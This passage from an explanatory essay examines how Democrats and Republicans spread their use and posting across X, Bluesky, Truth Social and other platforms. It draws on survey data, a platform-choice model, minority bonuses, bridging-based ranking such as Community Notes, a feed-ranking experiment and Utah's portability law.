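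Posting can shift this much even if nobody leaves. In this illustration, 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans visit a platform in both years, and the post counts are invented to match the survey's result.

| Year | Posts a month per Democrat | Posts a month per Republican | Democrats' share of posts | Platform opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 3 | 73% | −0.45 |
| 2024 | 2.7 | 3 | 47% | +0.05 |

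The same people visit the platform in both years, and the Republicans among them have not changed their habits. The Democrats still read it but post about a third as often. A survey of visitors would find no change in who visits, but anyone who judged the platform by its posts would conclude that the Democrats had left.

Törnberg reports that Democrats still visit X but post far less. The survey also found that political posting had declined overall, and that the people who felt most strongly for one party and against the other posted most. Most people who read about politics online write little about it. Shearer (2026) reports in *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?* that most Americans chat privately about news online, but only about a quarter post publicly.

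The illustration also shows that a 50-point swing does not mean that X became one-sided. The posts went from a heavy Democratic majority to near balance. According to the reward formula, this should have helped to keep the two sides together:

| User | Reward in 2020 (μ = 0.7) | Reward in 2024 (μ = 0.7) | Reward in 2020 (μ = 0.3) | Reward in 2024 (μ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
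| Republican | 0.25 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 |
| Either, on their own side's platform | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Republicans had good reason to look for another platform in 2020 at either diversity weight, and some joined Parler. By 2024 both parties would have been content on X if they valued diversity highly. Under the formula, Democrats had a reason to post less only if they mostly wanted approval (μ = 0.3), in which case their reward on Twitter falls by about half. They would have preferred their own platform in 2020 too, but Twitter had no large left-leaning alternative then.

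Democrats may also have stopped posting for reasons the formula leaves out. They may have disliked Musk's politics or the return of banned accounts, and X's ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists than the chronological feed did. Unlike a shift in the balance of posts, any of these could stop users who enjoy an evenly matched argument from posting.

### A more balanced set of platforms

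Törnberg also finds that nearly all the large platforms moved towards Republicans between 2020 and 2024. Most of them became more balanced as a result, though all of them still leaned Democratic. This fits poorly with the idea that users sort themselves onto like-minded platforms.

Part of the movement probably has nothing to do with platforms. Törnberg classified people by their vote in that year's election, and the country moved about six points towards the Republicans, from a Democratic lead of 4.5 points in the national vote to a Republican lead of 1.5. Some people who voted for Biden in 2020 and Trump in 2024 would have shifted a platform's balance without changing their online habits. But these voters can't account for most of the change in posting on X.

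The survey's "Other" category, which covers smaller platforms, did not grow, but it moved about 20 points towards the Democrats. Törnberg suggests that Republicans left one-sided platforms such as Truth Social for X, while Democrats retreated to Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads. But Truth Social did not exist in 2020, so Republicans in the "Other" category must have been using something else then. Parler is the likeliest candidate, since its use was rising steeply when the interviews took place, in the weeks after the 2020 election. If so, part of the 20-point change reflects Parler's brief rise and its removal.

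Many people also stopped using social media. The share of people who used no platforms rose by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and by about 7 points among those under 30. The average number of platforms that people used fell slightly, from 2.69 to 2.61.

### Who used which platform in 2026

Newer surveys show that X's user base has stayed mixed. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026. In this table, each party includes independents who lean towards it.

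| Platform | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| Facebook | 70% | 74% | 68% |
| Instagram | 51% | 47% | 56% |
| TikTok | 37% | 33% | 42% |
| Reddit | 25% | 20% | 32% |
| X | 18% | 20% | 19% |
| Truth Social | 4% | 7% | 1% |

X is one of the platforms in the table most evenly divided between the parties, but the gap used to be wider. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used it, according to *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025). By 2025, Republicans were more likely to use it, at 24% compared with 19% of Democrats. The following year, Democrats' use stayed at 19% and Republicans' use fell back to 20%.

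The Republican surge on X may therefore have been temporary, though a change of four points between two surveys could partly be sampling error. The 2026 survey's margin of error is 1.8 points for all adults and larger for each party. The surveys also measure only whether people ever use a platform, not who posts, and Törnberg's figures on posting stop in 2024.

Bluesky was much more one-sided. In the 2025 survey, 8% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans used it, according to techyes' *Pew social media landscape 2025*. Even so, more than twice as many Democrats used X as used Bluesky. Threads was used by 8% of adults, compared with 4% for Bluesky, and also attracted more Democrats than Republicans.

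### Bluesky after the peak

Bluesky's mobile app has since lost about half of its monthly users, falling from an average of about 22.1 million at the end of 2024 to 10.7 million between April and June 2026. Lagidze attributes these figures to an August 2026 TechCrunch report, which used data from the analytics company Similarweb.

The earlier figure comes from just after the election, when interest was unusually high. Neither figure includes people who use Bluesky in a web browser. The company publishes only the number of registered accounts, which was 44.8 million in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bluesky launches group chats and pivots to communities as growth stalls*). That number keeps rising even when people stop logging in. Those who stayed are fairly active, since about 29% of monthly users open the app on a given day, much the same as on Threads.

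bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026) counts 2.74 million active accounts for the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, of which 1.29 million posted. The site probably counts only accounts that did something visible, such as posting or liking, so its figure is not comparable with Similarweb's. It does show how small the group is that writes Bluesky's posts. Those 1.29 million accounts wrote 25 million posts that week, or about 19 each.

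Some people blame the decline on a lack of disagreement. Lagidze describes a study of all activity on Bluesky from December 2024 to May 2025, in which the smaller side on the most divisive topics made up 1% to 2% of users. The investor Mark Cuban, one of the platform's best-known users, complained in June 2025 that the lack of diverse opinions was hurting usage. Mike Masnick, who sits on Bluesky's board, replied that people don't join a knitting circle and then complain that everyone wants to talk about knitting. In the model's terms, Cuban was speaking for users with a high diversity weight and Masnick for users with a low one.

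The fall in numbers fits Cuban's account better, because users with a high diversity weight would rather be on a balanced platform. But people leave platforms for many reasons. Gottfried (2026), in *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*, reports that the most common reason for leaving was a loss of interest. X also shrank, from 21% of American adults in 2025 to 18% in 2026, although both sides used it. Bluesky is much smaller than its rivals, so network effects would favour them even if nobody cared about diversity.

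Some prominent writers have gone back to X for that kind of reason. *Why does this chart just go down?* (Birchler, 2026) quotes the technology writer M.G. Siegler on the return of Casey Newton, who runs the newsletter Platformer, and Federico Viticci of the site MacStories. Siegler writes that both would rather not use X but feel that their businesses require it, and adds that there has been no real surge in usage. X still has the largest audience for these writers, so they use it reluctantly, much as the students in the payment experiments stayed on apps that they wished did not exist.

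### Conversation within and between the new platforms

In *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, Ameen and Healey (2026) analysed about 1.3 million political posts from Bluesky and Truth Social in the six months before the 2024 election. They rated the news outlets that users cited from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), and the average was −1.34 on Bluesky and +1.25 on Truth Social. Users of a one-sided platform can still argue with one another, however, and few posts cite rated outlets. There was one rated source for about every 28 posts on Bluesky and one for every 20 on Truth Social.

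Ameen and Healey also cite a hand-labelled sample of Bluesky users in which 87.6% opposed Trump and 8.8% supported him. Opinions of Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent, were less uniform, with 49.2% supporting her and 11.2% opposing her. Some of those who opposed her were probably critics from the left.

In *Who Talks to Whom*, Li and Chen (2026) compared who replied to whom in discussions of the same topics over the same period on Bluesky, Mastodon and Truth Social. They found a pronounced echo chamber on Truth Social, where most users supported Trump or right-leaning views, although a few posted criticism and fact-checks. The effect was weaker on Mastodon, where people with different views often replied to each other, and on Bluesky, where moderate voices were at the centre of discussions.

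This is hard to reconcile with the other side making up 1% of Bluesky's users. Replies may look more mixed than links because people reply to posts they disagree with but rarely link to news sites they disagree with. Li and Chen also used language models to judge people's ideology, and the models may have classed ordinary Democratic opinions as moderate. Bluesky can also be an echo platform by the standards of the whole country while its users argue among themselves, as Democrats did over Harris.

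Ideas also travel between platforms whose users rarely meet. In *Bridging the Narrative Divide*, Gerard, Hanley and colleagues (2026) grouped posts on Truth Social and X by the stories or claims they promoted, or "narratives", and tracked how these moved between the two platforms. "Bridge users", who made up 0.33% of users and wrote 2.14% of the posts, introduced nearly 70% of the narratives that crossed over. On average, they wrote about six and a half times as many posts as the typical user would if posts were spread evenly.

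Because of this small group's reach, X's readers can come across Truth Social's stories without opening Truth Social. If a few hundred such people stopped posting on both platforms, far fewer stories would cross, even if the membership of each platform stayed the same. But the stories that cross may not connect the two political camps. X has a large right-wing population of its own, and a story from Truth Social may circulate among those users without reaching anyone on the left.

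### Mixed for readers, less so for posters

The surveys allow a rough comparison with the model's outcomes. In a group of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 19 Democrats would use X at the 2026 rates, and seven Republicans and one Democrat would use Truth Social. At the 2025 rates, one Republican and eight Democrats would use Bluesky. X therefore has about 70% of the users of these three platforms and is nearly balanced, while the other two are small, with mostly Republicans on Truth Social and mostly Democrats on Bluesky. That is close to the model's dominant mixed platform, which had a little over 80% of all activity in the simulations.

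A simple version of the polarization index, weighted by each platform's number of users, comes to about 0.25 for these three, where 1 would mean completely separate camps. Adding Facebook and YouTube reduces it to about 0.06, because both are far larger than X and nearly balanced. (Threads is missing from the calculation because its exact party split is not available. It would add to the Democratic side.)

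X is also a small part of most people's online lives. Gottfried and Park report that only 10% of American adults used it daily in early 2025, compared with 52% for Facebook and 48% for YouTube. Readers, and social media users as a whole, still gather on a few very large, politically mixed platforms. Facebook users mostly see posts from their own side, but this is because of their choice of contacts and the feed, not their choice of platform.

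The division is more visible among people who post about politics on text-based services. In 2020 most of them were Democrats on Twitter. By 2024 the Democrats who still visited X posted much less there, and many of the most enthusiastic had opened accounts on Bluesky, where they met few opponents. Even among these people the split is incomplete, since most left-leaning influencers kept their X accounts. If Democrats continue to post less on X, its posts could become one-sided while surveys of its visitors still show an even split.

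## Proposals for keeping opposing groups on one platform

When people want to post among both allies and opponents but nobody gains by switching platforms first, someone else has to change the conditions. A company could open a new platform and reward whichever side is outnumbered there. An existing platform could give more reach to posts that both sides like. Laws or technical standards could let people keep their followers when they switch platforms, though this would also make it easier for the two sides to separate.

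### A bonus for the smaller side

Banisch and colleagues tested the first idea in their full model with 1,000 users. They started with separate camps on four platforms and added a fifth, which every user valued at zero because nobody had tried it. Without the fifth platform, the camps broke up only when the diversity weight, μ, was above about 0.76. With it, users came together at values of μ about 0.1 lower, even though using it gave them no extra reward.

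The softmax rule helps explain why. If μ is 0.7 and each side has two platforms that its members value at 0.3, a user tries the new platform in about 4% of rounds but each of the other side's platforms in only 0.4%. About 40 people visit the new platform in the first round, roughly half from each side. If the imbalance between the sides is 0.16, which is typical for so few people, the smaller side gets a reward of 0.54 and the larger side 0.64, both well above the 0.3 they get on their own platforms.

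Banisch and colleagues then added a bonus of 0.05 for posting on the new platform and compared six ways of distributing it. "Minority" means the side with fewer posters on that platform in that round. The values in the last column are approximate because they are 0.76 minus the reported shifts.

| Who gets the bonus | Further fall in the μ needed | Camps come together above μ = |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.66 |
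| Everyone on the new platform | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| The minority, permanently | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| The minority, for 200 rounds | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| The minority, for 400 rounds | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| The minority, while the platform has under 20% of activity | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| The minority, when the platform opinion is beyond 0.05 either way | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The scheme in the last row worked as well as the temporary bonuses and cost about a tenth as much, because it pays nothing when the platform is close to balance.

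Only the permanent minority bonus usefully changes which outcomes are stable. With it, a mixed platform can last at any μ above 0.5. The temporary and conditional bonuses stop once the platform is established, and users then face the original rewards, under which a dominant mixed platform lasts only if μ is above about 0.6. That is probably why three of these schemes do not lower the threshold below 0.61.

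The bonus for everyone never stops, but it does not lower that limit either. The reward formula suggests a reason. An equal bonus leaves the gap between the two sides' rewards on a tilted platform as it was, so it does nothing to correct the tilt. A minority bonus reverses the gap while the tilt is small. At μ = 0.55, the smaller side gets more than the larger side until the split reaches about 53 to 47, so its members come back more often and restore the balance. (Between 0.5 and 0.58, a mixed platform would last once it existed, but users who start in separate camps do not get there.)

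A permanent bonus would be expensive. Banisch and colleagues suggest symbolic rewards instead, such as daily scores or messages telling people that they have "won" by being in the minority. Nobody has measured whether such a reward is worth as much to a real user as 0.05 is in the model. The company would also have to work out which side each user is on, and people could pretend to be on the smaller side.

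The assumption that a new platform starts neutral is the weakest, because it attracts people who are unhappy with the old one. Quelle and colleagues found that 31.3% of academics in the arts and humanities opened Bluesky accounts, compared with 13.3% in medicine and health. Academics who had tweeted about affirmative action, artificial intelligence or Twitter were more likely to join, and those who had tweeted about economic growth were less likely to. A new platform may therefore lean to one side from the start. It also starts with few people, which does not matter in the model but matters where network effects are strong.

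### Ranking by approval from both sides

Changing the ranking on a platform that people already use avoids the problem of attracting them to a new one. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, use "bridging" for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. One form of bridging-based ranking raises posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. Suppose 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing users have seen three posts:

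| Post | Likes from the left | Likes from the right | Total likes | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 60 | 2 | 62 | 2 |
| Attack on a left-wing politician | 5 | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| News that a local hospital is closing | 25 | 20 | 45 | 20 |

A feed that counts likes puts the hospital last. One that goes by the lower of the two numbers puts it first.

This example assumes that the platform knows who is on which side. X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections or context for posts and rate one another's notes, works it out from past ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula, here with different letters:

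predicted rating = m + g + q + (rater's position × note's position)

The number m is a baseline for all ratings, g is how generous this rater is, and q is how helpful the note is after removing the effect of positions. The software looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings so far. A note whose ratings divide raters along the usual lines gets a position far from zero rather than a high q. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), a note counts as helpful when q is at least 0.40. Under the simple majority rule that X used before, at least 84% of raters had to find it helpful.

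Suppose 90 raters are at position −1 and 10 are at +1, all equally generous (g = 0), and m is 0.3. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. All 90 rate note A helpful, and all 10 rate it not helpful. These ratings give note A a position of −0.5 and a q of 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the first group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. In each group, 80% rate note B helpful, which gives it a position of 0 and a q of 0.5. Under the old rule, X would have shown note A, with 90% approval, but not note B, with 80%. Under the bridging rule, it shows only note B.

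### What happened to the raters

X made the switch on 28 February 2022 and told contributors about it in a banner. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before with the seven months after, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. The positions the software inferred for raters and notes became less sharply divided into two clusters. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups also fell, from 0.74 to 0.65, but contributors disagreed more often, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32% to 39%.

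The pattern also held for contributors who were active in both periods, so new members alone do not explain it. It could still have other causes, since the change was not randomized and X was changing in other ways. The notes may not have improved much. Ten outside evaluators rated a sample of 160 notes, and those from the later period scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant.

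Requiring agreement across the divide also means that X shows fewer notes and shows them late. Bertani and colleagues cite estimates that only about 13% of posts with at least one note ever display one, and that it appears after 26 hours on average. Half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. *Community Notes* (2025) reports the criticism that bridging favours topics on which people can agree and may neglect claims that are contentious but easy to check. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a few very active contributors can affect how stable the notes are.

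All of this concerns notes, which are a small part of what people see on X. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that in June 2025 X began a pilot that asked some contributors to rate ordinary posts with early likes, in order to develop an algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different perspectives. According to Social Media Today, the ratings would not affect a post's reach, though X said they might later help "spotlight" such posts.

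### Bridging feeds tested on three platforms

The best test of bridging in an ordinary feed ran from September 2024 to February 2025, across the US presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 American adults a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. About 2,700 kept the normal ranking, and the others each got one of five alternatives.

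| Alternative feed | Dislike of the other party relative to one's own | Time on X |
|---|---|---|
| Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change | Up |
| The same, and lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | Down 0.042 standard deviations | Up |
| Showed posts that contradict stereotypes of the two parties | No significant change | Up |
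| Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | No significant change | Down |
| Added posts from credible and politically varied news sources | Down 0.044 standard deviations | Up |

(Not every rise in time on X was statistically significant on its own.)

Together, the five feeds reduced dislike by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as it grows in two and a half years in the United States on average. The effect is small, and people became cooler towards their own side as well as warmer towards the other. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in empathy for the other side or in support for partisan violence.

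The feed in the fourth row is the closest to the hospital example, and its results were disappointing. It was the only one that reduced time on X. However, it used a language model's predictions of which posts average Republicans and average Democrats would both find valuable, rather than real approval from both sides, and those predictions may have been poor.

The experiment covered only desktop computers, whereas most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed the feed for everybody, because journalists and politicians would then have a reason to write differently. They may be right, but such a change might also lead some authors to leave. A post that appeals only to one side would reach fewer people, including fewer allies, so an author who mainly wants approval would do better on a one-sided platform. Di Martino and colleagues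 warn that reducing polarization within one platform may achieve little if users keep their preferences and move between platforms. Banisch and colleagues similarly argue that extreme content may move elsewhere when a large platform makes it less visible.

### Moving with one's followers

Portability means people can take their contacts and posts to another service. Interoperability means people on different services can read and answer each other's posts without moving. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets users move an account to another host and keep their followers. Mastodon uses ActivityPub, which lets independent servers exchange posts.

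Both reduce the switching costs that hold people on a large platform. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) cites studies that link lower switching costs to higher user turnover and stronger competition, though some researchers doubt that this holds everywhere. Quelle and colleagues tracked academics who joined Bluesky from Twitter. Each additional 10% of old Twitter contacts that a person followed on the first day was associated with 12.6% more active days and a 16% longer stay. The researchers infer that portable networks would help new platforms more than economists have assumed. However, these academics were also more likely to remain active on X than colleagues who had never joined Bluesky, so some people who seem to be leaving a platform are only joining a second one in case the first gets worse.

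Whether portability would bring opposed groups together depends on what keeps them on their current platforms. In the tipping example, a large group had to leave together because a few people on a new platform would have had hardly any audience. If services exchanged all their posts, users would reach the full audience from any platform. A few left-wing users could then leave without losing any audience, so the two sides would separate onto different platforms faster.

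In Banisch and colleagues' model, users can switch platforms freely, yet opposing camps stay separate because a user who switches alone meets only disagreement. Allowing users to take their follower lists with them would not change that. Interoperability could help by letting people in each camp get reactions from the other without switching, which would in effect put both camps on one platform.

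A common technical standard makes contact between platforms possible, but the people who run each service and its users decide whether to connect. *Community by Design* (2025) lists Mastodon and Truth Social as services built on one such standard, ActivityPub, yet their users lean opposite ways.

Utah Code's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) requires social media companies to give users their data in a portable form, including their "social graph" of connections and interactions. When a user asks, companies must also share the data with other services through an open protocol that carries no licence fees. The law covers only users in Utah, and violations can cost up to $2,500 each. The code lists the original duties as effective from 1 July 2026 and amended ones as replacing them on 1 July 2027, but Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the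 amendment moved the start date to July 2027.

Under the amended version, companies will have five business days to hand over a copy of a user's data, and users can choose which parts to transfer. But other people will have to consent before their comments or interactions are included, according to the State of Utah's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026). The amended law also doesn't require any company to receive data from another. Truth Social and Bluesky, for example, would have to let users export their posts, but neither would have to accept posts from the other. The law therefore does more to help people leave a platform than to help opposing groups talk to each other.

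### Why a company would want a mixed audience

Companies earn money from attention, and Ovadya and Thorburn accept that ranking more for bridging means ranking less for engagement. How much engagement would be lost is an open question. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative feeds, taken together, cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. So X's own ranking apparently did not maximize the time people spent there. The changes are small, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might still refuse to lose about 20 seconds a day per user.

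Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mostly with the feeds that added news or contradicted stereotypes. Those feeds replaced some posts with ones from accounts that users did not follow, which may be what they disliked.

*Community by Design* proposes that churches, public broadcasters or employers could buy more reach for posts that their divided members agree on. Advertisers might also pay to reach a whole community, because people buy some things partly for what others will think. The design is untested, and a public broadcaster short of money may have higher priorities than a social media feed.

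Audience size may be a better commercial reason to keep both groups. The owner of a dominant mixed platform would lose a great deal if one side left, so it has a motive to prevent that. A newcomer has no such audience to protect and would have to offer the minority bonus first, hoping to attract one. An owner may also care more about politics than revenue.

### Whether contact with opponents helps

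People who want both sides on one platform usually assume that meeting opponents does some good. Research on face-to-face contact between groups supports this, and Ovadya and Thorburn describe the effects as quite robustly positive. Contact through a feed is different because people meet strangers, often through their angriest posts, and no one is running the conversation. Milli and colleagues found that the political posts Twitter's algorithm picked made readers feel worse about the other side. Showing Facebook users fewer like-minded posts had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

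The positive results are consistent but small. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with 2.1 points in the re-ranking experiment by Piccardi and colleagues and about 1 point in an earlier experiment that asked people to subscribe to news from the other side. A review of many attempts to reduce partisan dislike found an average reduction of 5.4 points, but most of those attempts were single sessions, and according to the review, it is doubtful that the effects would last.

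The kind of contact seems to matter more than the amount. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, a feed that raised constructive posts had no significant effect, while one that also lowered insults and outrage did. However, the two feeds did not differ significantly from each other. Posts that contradicted stereotypes introduced people to surprising opponents, but the main detectable effect was that people enjoyed the platforms less.

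### People who left to escape abuse

In Banisch and colleagues' model, separate camps suit people who mostly want approval (μ below 0.5). A bonus that draws them onto a mixed platform would get them to accept company they don't want.

The model also leaves out abuse. Opponents withhold approval, but they do not threaten anyone or post a person's address. Someone who enjoys argument may still leave a platform where strangers insult them for their religion or sexuality, and a small platform may be the only place where they can speak freely. *Community by Design* credits the internet with letting marginalized communities meet across long distances, which they could hardly have done on one platform full of people hostile to them. Other people may stay on a hostile platform but never post, as did some participants who found the discussions toxic in the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues.

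Separating opposing groups can also do harm. Some groups become harsher once they withdraw, as r/The_Donald did after it left Reddit and its moderation, and outsiders may suffer for it. A country has to settle some questions jointly, which is harder if people know their opponents only from the worst quotations that reach them. Ovadya and Thorburn say they want to create room for productive conflict and cooperation, not to make everybody agree. But the benefit would go to the public as a whole, and it is hard to ask the people who received the abuse to stay for that reason.

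Interoperability with a right to block may be the fairest arrangement for groups that leave a platform because of abuse. A group can run its own server, set its own rules, exchange posts with servers whose users behave decently and block the rest. A minority bonus only compensates for abuse, whereas enforcing rules against threats and insults on the large platform could remove the reason for leaving. Surveys could help distinguish people who left because of abuse from those who left because of disagreement by asking whether they would return if the insults stopped but the disagreement remained.
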